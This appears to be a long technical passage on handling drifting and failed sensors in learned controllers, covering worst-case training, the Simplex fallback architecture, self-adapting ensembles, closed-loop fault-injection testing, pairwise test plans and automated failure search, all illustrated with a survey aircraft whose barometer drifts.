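Targeted hiding estimates which type of input the network currently relies on most and hides that one. It also rewards the network for spreading its reliance evenly, which the random version didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which input to hide. The total also doesn't show differences between tasks. With all inputs available, the network trained with targeted hiding never closed a zipper, while the one with ordinary training did so three times out of five. The test removed images in the same way as the training had, so it is weak evidence of how the network would handle dirty or misaligned cameras.

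Memory can help a controller cope with short gaps in its sensor input. In *From Pixels to Cooperation Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one agent lost its sound input for half of the time steps. The success rate of a model that remembered earlier observations fell from 91.4% to 85.2%, while a version that only joined its inputs together succeeded 30.9% of the time. *MEMBOT* (2025) notes that most studies don't model persistent outages. Memory is also less useful against drift. In the survey aircraft, the stored value would be the take-off pressure, which is out of date.

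### Training against the worst case

In worst-case training, an adversary picks the most harmful error within a limit B, and the controller's parameters θ are chosen to do as well as possible against it:

max over θ of [ min over |δ| ≤ B of expected return(θ, δ) ]

where δ is the error added to the observation. For the survey aircraft's combined reading, the most harmful pressure error is always B itself, and the best weight on the barometer is 4/(5 + B²). With B = 25 m, the weight is 0.006. The controller practically ignores the barometer, and its random error on an ordinary day rises from 0.9 to 2.0 m. If engineers instead set B to 3 m because the short training flights never produced more, a 25 m error would still cost 7 m of height.

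The adversary can also hide inputs instead of changing them. *Admissable* (Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues, 2026) trained policies against such an adversary on three simulated tasks. These policies withstood deliberate hiding of inputs better than policies trained with random hiding. This is direct evidence about attacks, but not about errors caused by weather.

### Dropping or down-weighting a doubtful sensor

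After training, a weight can still be updated in flight using the formula for w, with s as the pressure error expected since the last zeroing. If that error grows by 8.3 m an hour, the barometer's weight should fall from 0.8 at take-off to 0.43 after 15 minutes and 0.05 after an hour. This requires weather statistics and a clock, but no alarm. A neural network has no single weight to reduce, so engineers would combine the sensors in a filter and give the network the result.

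After an alarm, the aircraft can stop using the barometer completely. If the alarm was false, the only harm is that random error rises to 2 m, so a sensitive monitor with frequent false alarms is acceptable. But the alarm has to identify the right sensor. The Hakuto-R lander stopped using a correct sensor and had nothing to replace it. The controller must also be able to work without the barometer, which is a good reason to hide that input during training.

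### The Simplex arrangement

If no remaining sensor lets the main controller do its job, a simpler controller can take over. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command. It may be a neural network that nobody has proved safe.
2. A switching rule checks whether the command would keep the system in its safe region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can avoid danger from then on.
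3. If so, the command goes through.
4. If not, the fallback takes over.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback doesn't have to do the main controller's job. The survey aircraft's fallback, for example, could climb and fly home.

The main controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. As the aircraft dived, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery did not depend on why the pilot had stopped flying. With such a backup, engineers can also change the main controller without repeating the safety proof.

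However, the proof assumes that the switching rule has the correct state. If the survey aircraft's rule uses the barometer, it calculates a clearance of 20 m until the aircraft hits the trees. If the fallback also uses the barometer to hold 60 m, switching to it changes nothing. Both therefore need another source of height, such as the rangefinder, although the fallback could instead use a command that needs no height reading, such as a climb at fixed throttle. A second copy of the same controller would not help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that copies can share design faults, and that different algorithms or types of sensor reduce this risk.

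The X-31's fixed-gain mode would have been a suitable fallback, but a rule for switching to it automatically would have needed some sign of trouble other than the false airspeed.

### Switching before the last recoverable state

Hobbs and colleagues separate allowed states from safe ones. A car 2 feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit it yet, so its state is allowed, but it can no longer stop. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest braking, the car is safe only if

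v² ≤ 2ad

For an aircraft descending at speed v, the height lost before it levels out is

vτ + v²/(2a)

where τ is the time needed to detect the problem and switch, and a is now the upward acceleration. With v = 3 m/s, τ = 1 s and a = 2 m/s², the aircraft loses 5.3 m. The treetops are at 40 m, so the last recoverable height is 45.3 m. A rule that switches at 43 m is too late, even though the aircraft is still above the trees.

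The rule also has to allow for rangefinder noise. A margin of three standard deviations, or 6 m, raises the switching height to 51.3 m. At a descent speed of 5 m/s, the switching height is 57.3 m, so an ordinary gust could trigger the fallback on a normal flight. Engineers could avoid this by limiting the descent speed.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge of the design. Its rule is to calculate all the positions the vehicle could soon reach and switch if any of them touches an obstacle. If the vehicle's position is uncertain, the calculation has to start from every position that the sensor error allows.

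Some good fallbacks are too complicated to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks avoided collisions between F-16s even though they sometimes proposed unsafe commands. These checks still depend on a correct estimate of the state.

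Designers must also decide when the fallback should hand control back to the main controller. In the traditional design, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), the fallback stays in control for good. Their *Neural Simplex Architecture* adds a way to return. A drifting sensor makes an early return dangerous. Suppose the main controller relies on the barometer alone and the fallback climbs back to 60 m. If the main controller then takes over with the same bad reading, it will descend again. A return therefore requires both a safe height and a correct reading, for example after the operator has zeroed the barometer.

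### Self-repairing ensembles

A fallback usually ends the mission. Adaptation changes the controller during operation so that the mission might continue. Three studies from 2026 give an idea of how well this works, but all three are simulations.

Lemmel and colleagues trained ensembles of recurrent networks, which have memory, on 50 recorded runs by an expert policy. Each network received a different random selection of the inputs and output an action and its uncertainty. The controller combined the actions, giving more weight to networks with lower uncertainty. After every step, it adjusted each network towards the combined action, without needing the expert.

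They tested three sensor faults:

- *A shifted reading.* They added 0.1 to one leg angle of a four-legged robot, which stopped it from walking. With adaptation, ensembles whose networks received 50% or 70% of the inputs recovered almost completely over 100 episodes. An ensemble whose networks all received every input did not recover.
- *A failed sensor.* They fixed another leg angle at zero. An ensemble with half of the inputs hidden recovered partially.
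- *Increasing noise.* They gradually added noise to two inputs of a running robot. With adaptation, it travelled further before collapsing.

The ensembles needed both random masking and adaptation to recover from the shifted reading. With masking, some networks don't receive the faulty input and can correct the others. If each of ten networks receives a random half of the inputs, about five will avoid one faulty sensor, but on average only about one will avoid three faulty sensors. Lemmel and colleagues haven't tested several kinds of sensor fault at once.

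The method also assumes that a network becomes less confident when its input is wrong. But when the barometer falls, its readings still look familiar, so a network that uses it may stay confident. If that network outputs an uncertainty of 1 and a network using the rangefinder outputs 2, the barometer network's action gets 80% of the weight in the combined action. Each update then pulls the rangefinder network towards the barometer network, which is the worse of the two.

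### A model that relearns its sensors

Nuchkrua and Boonto adapt a model instead of a policy. Their controller predicts the next observation and measures its surprise:

S = −log p(next observation)

It then changes the model to make the observed value more likely. A larger S also widens the safety margin, and each step can change the model only by a limited amount.

The simulated system has two states, and the controller has to make the first follow a wave with an amplitude of 1. After 300 steps, the relation between states and readings begins to drift. The first reading eventually becomes 1.35 times the first state plus 0.10 times the second. If the second state stays near zero, a controller that makes this reading follow the wave gives the first state an amplitude of only 1/1.35, or about 0.74.

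The fixed-model controller had a persistent error. A controller with fixed safety margins stayed within its limits but couldn't correct the bias, while the adaptive controller restored its tracking. Removing either the limit on change or the adjustable margin worsened tracking or caused the controller to exceed its safety limits.

This is good evidence that a system can relearn a drifting sensor when nothing else changes. But each of the three tests changed only the sensing or only the dynamics. The proof that the model changes by a limited amount also assumes that the maximum step shrinks as surprise grows, whereas in the description of the method, the model adapts faster when surprise is large.

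### Detecting a shift without being able to correct it

In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) made the torso of a simulated two-legged walker three or five times as heavy. The walker was controlled from images, and the change affected its dynamics, not its sensors. A detector scored shifted inputs higher than normal ones at least 99% of the time, but using this detection to improve the walking was much harder.

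Zhao found that retraining the whole controller on the shifted task lowered its performance in normal conditions by 20.1 points in one set of runs and 49.7 in another. Applying a single correction everywhere lowered it by 409.9 points. The best method Zhao tried left the original controller unchanged, used the detector to recognise the type of shift, and added a small learned correction to each action. It raised the return by 5 to 8 points, from about 26, without a significant loss in normal conditions.

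That gain is statistically reliable but small. The unadapted controller scored about 935 on the same task with changed friction, so the correction recovered less than 1% of the score lost to the heavier torso. The detector was also much worse at telling shifts apart. Eight methods for separating known changes in mass from new ones did little better than chance.

### Adapting the wrong part

An adaptive system needs to know what has changed as well as that something has. Suppose a command u changes the survey aircraft's height x by Bu at each step, and the sensor multiplies the height by C:

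xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + Buₜ

yₜ = Cxₜ

The readings then follow

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + CBuₜ

The reading's response to commands depends only on the product CB, so if it becomes 20% stronger, the sensor's scale may have changed to 1.2, or the aircraft may be responding more strongly. The table gives the height at which the aircraft settles when the controller tries to hold 60 m.

| True cause | System corrects its sensor model | System corrects its dynamics model |
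|---|---|---|
| Sensor scale of 1.2 | 60 m | 50 m |
| Stronger response of the aircraft | 72 m | 60 m |

In all four cases the corrected model predicts the readings perfectly, so the alarm stops and the error can last indefinitely. An offset and a steady disturbance are just as hard to tell apart with one sensor.

A correction can also outlast its cause, as the moisture correction on the B-2 did. An adaptive controller could make the same mistake automatically.

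Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, argue that a system can't estimate its state without knowing the dynamics, or learn the dynamics without knowing its state. They tested a simulated walker with some sensor inputs hidden, with changed dynamics (delayed actions or a heavier torso), and with both. In one severe case, the hidden inputs alone reduced performance by 19% and the changed dynamics alone by 27%. Together they reduced it by 77%, far more than the 46% sum of the separate losses.

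That case isn't typical. The combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of the 120 configurations. The proportion was about 23% with delayed actions and 9% without. Testing sensor and dynamics faults separately would therefore often give a fair estimate of the combined loss, but would sometimes miss a collapse.

Banerjee and Goan also propose a warning signal for the combined problem. One of its two terms is calculated from the share of inputs that are hidden and the length of the delay. The experimenters knew both values, but an operator facing a hidden coupling would not.

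### Slow adaptation, reference sensors and limits on change

When a model adapts slowly, brief errors change it less. Suppose the survey aircraft continually estimates its barometer's offset by comparing barometric height with satellite height, and the estimate closes about 63% of any gap from the measured offset within a time T. The table shows the effect of a 4 m satellite error that lasts 10 minutes, and the eventual lag when pressure falls by 1 hPa an hour.

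| T | False correction after 10 minutes | Lag behind the falling pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.5 m | 1.4 m |
| 20 minutes | 1.6 m | 2.8 m |
| 60 minutes | 0.6 m | 8.3 m |

Slower adaptation reduces the false correction but increases the lag. If the satellite error lasted for hours, the system would eventually learn it at any of these speeds.

A protected reference handles lasting errors better. It can be a sensor that the adaptive system checks the other sensors against but never recalibrates, provided it doesn't share their sources of error. The survey aircraft could use its rangefinder this way. The reference can also be a known physical condition, such as the zero height at the landing site.

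Similarly, Banerjee and Goan protected their models by freezing them after training, because further learning would have absorbed the fault and hidden it. But a frozen model can't learn the new dynamics, so they propose keeping one frozen set of models as a reference and another that continues to learn. They also suggest making the system perform diagnostic movements when it can't tell the causes apart. They didn't test either remedy. Extra movement would not help with the scale error unless there were a second sensor, because every command gives the same product CB.

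*DC4L* (Lin, Jang and colleagues, 2024) instead corrects images before they reach a classifier, comparing the results with a fixed set of clean images. It stops when the images are close enough to that set or further changes no longer help. It raised average accuracy by up to 14.21%, but the result is only for image classification, where correcting one image doesn't affect the next.

Limiting how much a system can adapt reduces the damage if it adapts the wrong part. *Structured Action-Effect Observables for Residual RL under Hidden Actuator Drift* (Babu, 2026), a Stanford student project, added bounded corrections to a frozen controller in simulation. The corrections helped in several tests where the actuators changed gradually, but made some results worse after abrupt changes. The evidence is weak because most results come from only three runs, and it doesn't cover sensor faults.

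Engineers should limit the total correction as well as each step, because small steps in the same direction add up. At 0.1 m a minute, a false correction would use up the survey aircraft's 20 m margin in a little over three hours. With a total limit of 10 m, the aircraft would still be 10 m above the trees in calm air if the whole correction were false. If a larger correction seems necessary, the system can switch to the fallback instead of continuing to adapt.

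## Designing tests for drifting inputs

Ordinary flights rarely contain the errors that monitors and fallbacks exist to handle, so a test has to create them. Engineers can do this in five steps:

1. Choose factors from the list of environmental variables.
2. Give each factor a range that extends beyond its training range.
3. Choose drift profiles, which set how each error develops over time.
4. Write down the safety limits before the first run.
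5. Run closed-loop tests and compare the true state with the limits.

### Choosing factors, ranges and limits

The best factors to test first are the most worrying ones in the sensitivity ranking, such as ground-level pressure for the survey aircraft. Three levels per factor are usually enough for a first plan: one inside the training range, one at the edge of what is plausible, and one beyond that edge. The first checks that the controller works in the test set-up at all. The last is useful because the plausible range was an estimate and may be too narrow.

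The test range has to be defined in terms of the total fall in pressure, which causes the error. Pressure sometimes fell by 1 hPa an hour during training, but training covered a total fall of only 0.3 hPa. A 20-minute test at 1 hPa an hour would repeat the training conditions, so the test has to last three hours or start with the barometer already wrong.

The safety limits come from the 20 m between the aircraft and the treetops. Recovering from a descent at 3 m/s takes 5.3 m, so the limits allow 6 m for that and another 5 m for gusts, which leaves 9 m for sensor errors. The aircraft's height, averaged over a minute, must therefore stay above 51 m, and it must never drop below 46 m, even in a gust. The alarm has to come before the aircraft has lost 6 m, which leaves 3 m for the response. If the pressure drifts by 3 hPa an hour, the aircraft takes about seven minutes to lose those 3 m.

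If engineers set these limits after seeing the results, they can choose ones that the controller happens to meet. For example, they might accept a flight in which the aircraft sank to 48 m because it cleared the trees by 8 m, overlooking that a gust could have pushed it into them.

### Why steps and slow ramps need separate tests

If the barometer's error jumps by 8.3 m in one test and grows to 8.3 m over an hour in another, an aircraft without a monitor ends up at about 51.7 m in both. But a rate limit can catch only the jump, so passing the first test is no evidence that the aircraft would pass the second.

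The speed of a ramp also matters. The values in the table are for the cumulative-sum test from the detection section, which compares barometer and satellite heights once a minute. They assume no noise.

| Fall in pressure | Alarm after | Height lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 hPa an hour | 155 minutes | 2.1 m |
| 1 hPa an hour | 26 minutes | 3.6 m |
| 3 hPa an hour | 12 minutes | 5 m |
| 10 hPa an hour | 6 minutes | 8 m |
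| 1 hPa at once | 3 minutes | 8.3 m |

The slowest ramp takes the longest to detect but causes the least height loss, so engineers who recorded only the detection delay would mistakenly think it the most dangerous. A pressure fall of 10 hPa an hour is extreme for weather, but a pressure opening that is slowly becoming blocked could have the same effect. A fall at that rate would cause more than the permitted 6 m of height loss and still be far too slow for a rate limit to detect.

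Intermittent faults need their own test. If water in the opening adds 8.3 m for one minute in every ten, the cumulative sum rises by 6.8 m during that minute and falls back to zero over the next nine. It may never trigger an alarm, even though the aircraft descends by 8.3 m each time. Another useful test profile is an error that is present during zeroing and disappears in flight, as the moisture did on the B-2.

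### Why replaying recorded data isn't enough

In a replay test, engineers feed recorded readings to the controller and examine its commands. The commands can't affect the next reading because it is already recorded. The test therefore leaves out the chain of effects that Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*. A change in the surroundings can alter a vehicle's path only by altering an observation, which alters a decision and then everything that follows.

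A sensor delay that looks harmless in a replay can make the aircraft unstable in flight. Suppose the controller commands 1 m/s of climb or descent for each metre of altitude error, and the barometer's reading is 2 seconds late. In a replay of a calm flight, the commands are the same size as they would be without the delay, but come 2 seconds later. In flight, the late corrections make the aircraft overshoot. Each swing is nearly twice as large as the one before, so an oscillation of 0.5 m grows to 5 m in under half a minute.

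Replay can also make a useless monitor look good. If an error that grows by 8.3 m an hour is added to a recording at a steady 60 m, the replayed reading climbs with the error, and an alarm set at 65 m goes off after 36 minutes. In a real flight, the controller would keep the reading at 60 m by descending, so the alarm would not go off before the aircraft hit the trees.

Recorded flights are still the right material for counting false alarms. Recorded data can also be used in tests where the policy's own mistakes affect what it sees next. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested driving policies in VISTA, a simulator that redraws recorded road images to show the view from wherever the policy has steered the car.

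A closed-loop comparison should use the same random gusts with and without the sensor error, so that differences between gusts don't skew the result. Zhao ran the simulated walker with and without its learned corrections on the same 30 random seeds. Under that stricter test, an earlier version of the method showed no consistent benefit.

### Adding the error in software or changing the environment

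The simplest way to create a sensor error is to add a number to the reading in software. This method is inexpensive and exactly repeatable, and engineers can stop the error instantly. It even works in real flights. The aircraft can fly 200 m higher than usual, over imaginary treetops, while the software subtracts 200 m from every height reading and adds the drift to the barometer's. The test covers everything downstream of the point where the error enters, including the controller, the monitor and the fallback.

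But the engineer has to decide in advance how large the error is and which readings it affects. Changing the physical environment can reveal couplings that nobody would have thought to add:

- *Unlisted effects.* No false airspeed injected into the X-31's computers would have revealed that its probe heater wasn't connected.
- *One cause, several sensors.* Cold may affect the barometer, the rangefinder's mounting and the battery together. If the software changes only the barometer, the other sensors stay accurate and the monitor has an unrealistically easy job.
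- *Effects of the system's own actions.* At Taum Sauk, the water from the pumps moved the level sensors. A software test would have left them where they were.
- *Effects that depend on history.* A sensor that has frozen may not recover at the temperature where it froze.

Physical tests are slow and hard to repeat, and engineers can't produce a storm on demand, but they can sometimes imitate its effect on a sensor. If the operator zeroes the barometer at the foot of a slope, 8.3 m below the survey site, it reads 8.3 m too high over the site, just as it would after a pressure fall of 1 hPa. To imitate a gradual change while keeping the control loop closed, a pump can vary the pressure around a real barometer as a simulator calculates the pressure at the aircraft's current height.

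The two methods work best when a physical test first measures the error and software then applies it in many simulated flights. Repeating a few cases with both methods is worthwhile, because a difference in the results means that the software version leaves something out.

### Changing one factor at a time: KAGE-Bench

If several conditions change between training and testing, a drop in performance doesn't identify the cause. For *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a simple platform game in which a character has to run and jump to the right. Its renderer has dozens of settings for features such as background, colour and lighting. Each of the 34 tests changes one kind of visual feature between training and evaluation and keeps the game's rules and physics the same.

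In the terms used earlier, this changes p(o | s) and nothing else. For a controller that acts only on the current image, the probability of action a in state s is

p(a | s) = Σ p(a | o) p(o | s)

where the sum is over all possible images o. A new background can alter the result only through the last factor, so any loss of performance comes from how the controller responds to the new images. The formula doesn't cover a controller with memory, whose action also depends on earlier images. For slow drift, that is an important omission.

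The researchers trained a standard image-based controller ten times for each test. The table gives averages for the six groups.

| What changed | Success before | Success after | Fall in distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and image filters | 83% | 11% | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 21% |
| Colour of the layout | 86% | 32% | 4% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 30% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% | 4% |
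| Character's appearance | 76% | 60% | 2% |

Test results depend heavily on the measure used. With random colour changes, the character's average progress rose by 3.6%, while its success rate fell by 91%. Success rates can also mislead. A controller that ignores the screen and always jumps to the right succeeds in 59% of games. In five of the six groups, the trained controller had a lower success rate than that after the change. Yet the always-jump controller scores very poorly, because the game penalises jumping. Engineers should set both the measures and the limits in advance, and run a crude controller for comparison.

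Results at one level of a factor may also be a poor guide to results at other levels. Adding other characters to the scene made almost no difference, but adding seven shapes that looked like the player's character cut success by 92%. Whether a claim of robustness to distracting objects held up would depend on which objects the tester picked.

The ranking of the groups is weak evidence about other systems. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 tests after a trial with the same type of controller, and some of the changes are extreme, such as inverting every hue. They also recorded the best value each measure reached at any point in training. An operator has to pick one version of the controller, so the success rates after a change are probably optimistic.

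### Changing several factors: the driving study

Real-world conditions seldom change one at a time. Mallak and Maalouf described each driving scene by five factors: rural or urban setting, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained policies on one combination, then tested them in scenes that differed from it in one, two or three factors. Each test had 100 runs of 200 simulator steps.

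The table gives average success for five policies trained in rural areas on dry summer days. Each policy succeeded every time or almost every time in those conditions. The first three received image features from a large network that other researchers had trained on huge image collections.

| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With BLIP-2 features | 89% | 88% | 90% |
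| With CLIP features | 87% | 85% | 89% |
| With DINO features | 86% | 82% | 85% |
| Transformer, no pretrained features | 63% | 56% | 49% |
| Convolutional network, no pretrained features | 41% | 41% | 39% |

Three changes were not really easier than two for the policies with pretrained features. The averages in each column come from different scenes, and the scenes with three changes may have been milder. A single score per number of changes is therefore a poor guide to any particular combination of changes.

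The effects of separate factors weren't additive either. Moving from country to city lowered success by 31% on average, and so did moving from day to night. Both together lowered it by 29%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges easier to see. Moving from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered success by 81%. That figure must come from policies trained in spring, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

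A single policy using BLIP-2 features succeeded 92% of the time in the country at night, 61% in the city by day, and 85% in the city at night. A tester who ran only the combined condition, the city at night, would have missed the policy's worst result, in the city by day.

The study's summary lists the city and nightfall as the largest single changes, but its results include drops of 85% from autumn to spring and 67% from night to day. It also attributes a gain of 11.8 percentage points to more training data, but that comparison changed the training season too. With the season fixed, the gain was 57.2 − 52.4 = 4.8 points.

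The BLIP-2 policy also takes almost 2.4 seconds to make each decision, and a car at 30 m/s travels about 70 m in that time. The simulation ran at 30 frames a second, so it very likely left out this delay. A closed-loop test of a real system has to include it.

### Covering every pair in fifteen runs

Eight factors with three levels each have 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Testing them all at three hours each would take more than two years. Pairwise coverage requires only that every level of each factor occur at least once with every level of each other factor. There are 28 pairs of factors with nine combinations of levels each, or 252 in all, and a single run covers 28 of them.

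Call the factors A to H and number the levels 1 to 3. For four factors, these nine runs cover every pair:

1111, 1223, 1332, 2122, 2231, 2313, 3133, 3212, 3321

To extend this to eight factors, give E to H the same levels as A to D, so that the second run becomes 1223 1223. This covers everything except unequal levels of A and E, B and F, C and G, and D and H. Six more runs supply those:

1111 2222, 1111 3333, 2222 1111, 2222 3333, 3333 1111, 3333 2222

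That makes 15 runs. It is a good bargain, but it leaves three kinds of gap.

The 15 runs can miss a failure that needs three factors, because they cover at most 840 of the 1,512 combinations of three levels. For example, the fall in ground-level pressure (A) and the satellite receiver (F) are both at level 3, the worst, only in the ninth run, 3321 3321. The rangefinder (G) is at level 2 in that run and still gives half of its readings, so no run tests the most dangerous case, a fast pressure fall with both the satellite receiver and the rangefinder lost.

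A second factor can also mask a failure. Suppose that at level 2 the pressure falls by 1 hPa an hour and the satellite height is 4 m too high for the first hour. The satellite error partly cancels the barometer's, so the alarm comes after about 54 minutes instead of 26. By then the aircraft has lost 7.5 m, more than the 6 m limit. These two errors occur together only in the fifth run, 2231 2231. In that run, factor B also makes the barometer's reading jump, which would set off an alarm early and hide the failure.

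Finally, the levels may straddle the value that causes trouble, and no arrangement of runs helps with a factor that isn't on the list.

Engineers can fill some of these gaps by adding the combinations they already know to be dangerous, with everything else at level 1. They should also run each factor by itself. If a pairwise run fails, the single-factor results help show whether one factor was enough to cause the failure.

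### Keeping some factors from the developers

Developers who know the test factors can train for them. In KAGE-Bench, a controller trained on a black background lost 93% of its success when the background became a photograph, while one trained on three photographs lost none when it was tested on a fourth. That is a real improvement, but it is little evidence of how the controller would handle a change in lighting. Controllers trained with random colours and blanked-out patches did better on seven of the eight hardest tests, but still lost much of their success.

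An independent tester should withhold one or two whole factors from the developers, along with their ranges and profiles. Testing new levels of a known factor is a weaker check. A withheld factor is the closest a planned test can come to a hidden coupling, because the developers have had no chance to prepare the controller for it.

The developers should learn the details of the test only after the result is final. Once they know them, they will understandably fix the problem, so the tester will need a new factor for the next version. The method can only test factors that somebody has thought of.

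### Searching for failures automatically

A fixed test plan covers a few values of each factor, while falsification is an automated search for any conditions that make a system break a stated safety rule. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into four steps: state the rule, choose a score that measures how close a run came to breaking it, choose a search algorithm, and run it until it finds a failure or has covered enough of the possibilities.

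For the survey aircraft, the rule could be that the true height x(t) never drops below 46 m. If w stands for all the disturbances in a run, such as gusts and pressure changes, the score is

ρ(w) = min over t of [x(t) − 46]

A negative score is a failure. An aircraft with only a barometer and no monitor scores 14 without any disturbance. A pressure fall of 1 hPa lowers the score to 5.7, and a fall of 2 hPa lowers it to −2.6. A pass or fail result would be the same for the first two runs, but the algorithm can use the drop in score between them to search for a failure.

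A search algorithm proposes disturbances, simulates their effects and uses the scores to choose the next disturbances. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists genetic algorithms, tree search and reinforcement learning among the methods in use. None of them requires knowledge of the controller's internals.

The lowest score often belongs to an absurd scenario, such as a downdraught that no aircraft could survive. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look instead for the most likely failure:

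maximise p(w) subject to ρ(w) < 0

where p(w) is the probability density of the disturbances. The search treats a run as a sequence of choices, one disturbance per time step. It simulates many sequences and rewards those that are probable and end in failure. In the tree-search version, every choice is a branch. The search keeps an estimate of each branch's value and spends most of its runs on promising branches, while still trying neglected ones. It can work even if the simulator hides its internal state, provided the search can set the seed of the random number generator.

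According to *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), the simulator needs only functions to reset, advance by one step, and report whether the run has ended. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that reinforcement learning with a neural network was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

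Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and told its developers about the near-collisions they found. A variant searches for cases where a new system fails and an older one doesn't. This variant would suit a survey operator who has just retrained a controller.

### What the search can't find

The most likely failure is only as good as the probabilities. Suppose the aircraft without a monitor faces a pressure fall of Δ hPa and a gust that pushes it down by G metres, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. It fails when

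8.3Δ + G = 14

and the most likely failure is the point on this line where Δ²/σ_Δ² + G²/σ_G² is smallest. Let σ_G be 2 m.

| Source of the pressure statistics | σ_Δ | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three-hour weather records | 1 hPa | 1.6 hPa fall and 0.8 m gust |
| Short training flights | 0.1 hPa | 0.25 hPa fall and 12 m gust |
| Simulator without weather | – | 14 m gust |

When the search uses statistics from the training flights, it attributes failures to the gusts, and if the simulator leaves out ground-level pressure, it can't identify any other cause. The search is therefore least useful for couplings that nobody thought to model. Lee and colleagues also point out that such methods generally can't prove the absence of failures.

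One partial remedy is to let the search add an arbitrary error to each reading without specifying a cause, as randomised training does. But the probability of such an error is unknown, so the engineer has to judge which failures are realistic.

The search may also keep finding the same kind of failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported that the search tended to find unavoidable crashes and to repeat the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider variety of crashes. Many failures from one search may therefore come from a single fault.

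### Tracing the cause of a failure

A failing run found by search usually includes many disturbances that had nothing to do with the failure. Elimelech and colleagues look for a *sufficient explanation*, a set of conditions that reproduces the failure by itself and includes nothing unnecessary. They tested this on 32 crashes of a simulated car on a track with up to 15 obstacles. Their program removed obstacles and reran the simulation. It counted the crash as reproduced only if the car hit the same obstacle, since a different crash needs a different explanation.

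Trying every subset soon requires many simulation runs. A faster method first simulates a random sample of changes to estimate how much each obstacle mattered. It then adds the obstacles in order of estimated importance until the crash returns, and finally removes any that aren't needed. The table gives median numbers of simulation runs, with 200 used for the sample.

| Obstacles | Obstacles in the explanation | Runs, every subset | Runs, faster method |
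|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The faster method is useful only in scenes with more factors. The survey aircraft has eight, which make just 256 subsets, so engineers might as well try them all.

Obstacles are either there or not, but a pressure fall has a size. A follow-up, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore considers how far a condition has to change before the failure disappears. If d is the smallest such change that includes a given condition, its responsibility is

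1/(1 + d)

In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the collision, so the older method rated all five equally. The new method scored them 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36, and the top three were the ones that explained the crash. Across 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, the new method's ranking was better than the older method's in 74 and equal in one.

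For example, suppose the survey aircraft hits the trees in a run with a pressure fall of 3 hPa an hour, no satellite signal, no rangefinder and cold air. If it still hits them in a repeat run at normal air temperature, the cold isn't part of the explanation. If restoring either the satellite signal or the rangefinder prevents the crash, then the crash depends on losing both.

Both studies changed obstacles, not sensor errors, and assumed that nothing else in the simulation varied. If the simulation included random gusts, engineers would have to repeat the same gusts in every run. The explanation can also involve only the simulator's variables.

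### The test plan for the survey aircraft

In this plan, the aircraft uses its barometer to measure altitude. A rate limit checks for jumps, the cumulative-sum test compares barometric height with satellite height, and the rangefinder supports the fallback. The tester withholds factors B and G, so the developers' copy omits those two rows.

| Factor | In training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Drift profile |
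|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fall in ground-level pressure | Up to 0.3 hPa | 0.1 hPa an hour | 1 hPa an hour | 3 hPa an hour | Ramp for up to three hours |
| B. Barometer's pressure opening | Clear | Clear | Reads 8.3 m too high | Reads 8.3 m too high for one minute in ten | Step at level 2, intermittent at level 3 |
| C. Air colder than standard | 20 °C range | 0 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C | Constant |
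| D. Change in sensor temperature | 10 °C | 0 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C | Ramp over ten minutes, then back |
| E. Change in airspeed | 10 m/s | 0 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s | Steps a few minutes apart |
| F. Satellite height | Normal | Normal | 4 m too high for the first hour | No signal | Step |
| G. Rangefinder | Normal | Normal | Half of readings missing | No readings | Intermittent at level 2, step at level 3 |
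| H. Movement in vertical gusts | Up to 5 m | 1 m | 5 m | 8 m | Random |

The plan needs 33 simulated flights: one with everything at level 1, 16 that change a single factor, the other 14 pairwise runs, and the two dangerous combinations that the pairwise set misses or masks. Chamber tests should supply the errors for B, C and D. A few flights with real hardware, at a safe height, can then check the simulator. Errors from different factors may add up, so a run can fail even if each of its factors passes alone. Cold air and a warm sensor, for instance, could together use 7.4 m of the 9 m allowance. The next section addresses how many times to repeat each flight.

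The tester separately measures time to hazard in simulation, in calm air and with the response to alarms switched off. If the measured time is much shorter than the calculated time, the calculation is missing something.

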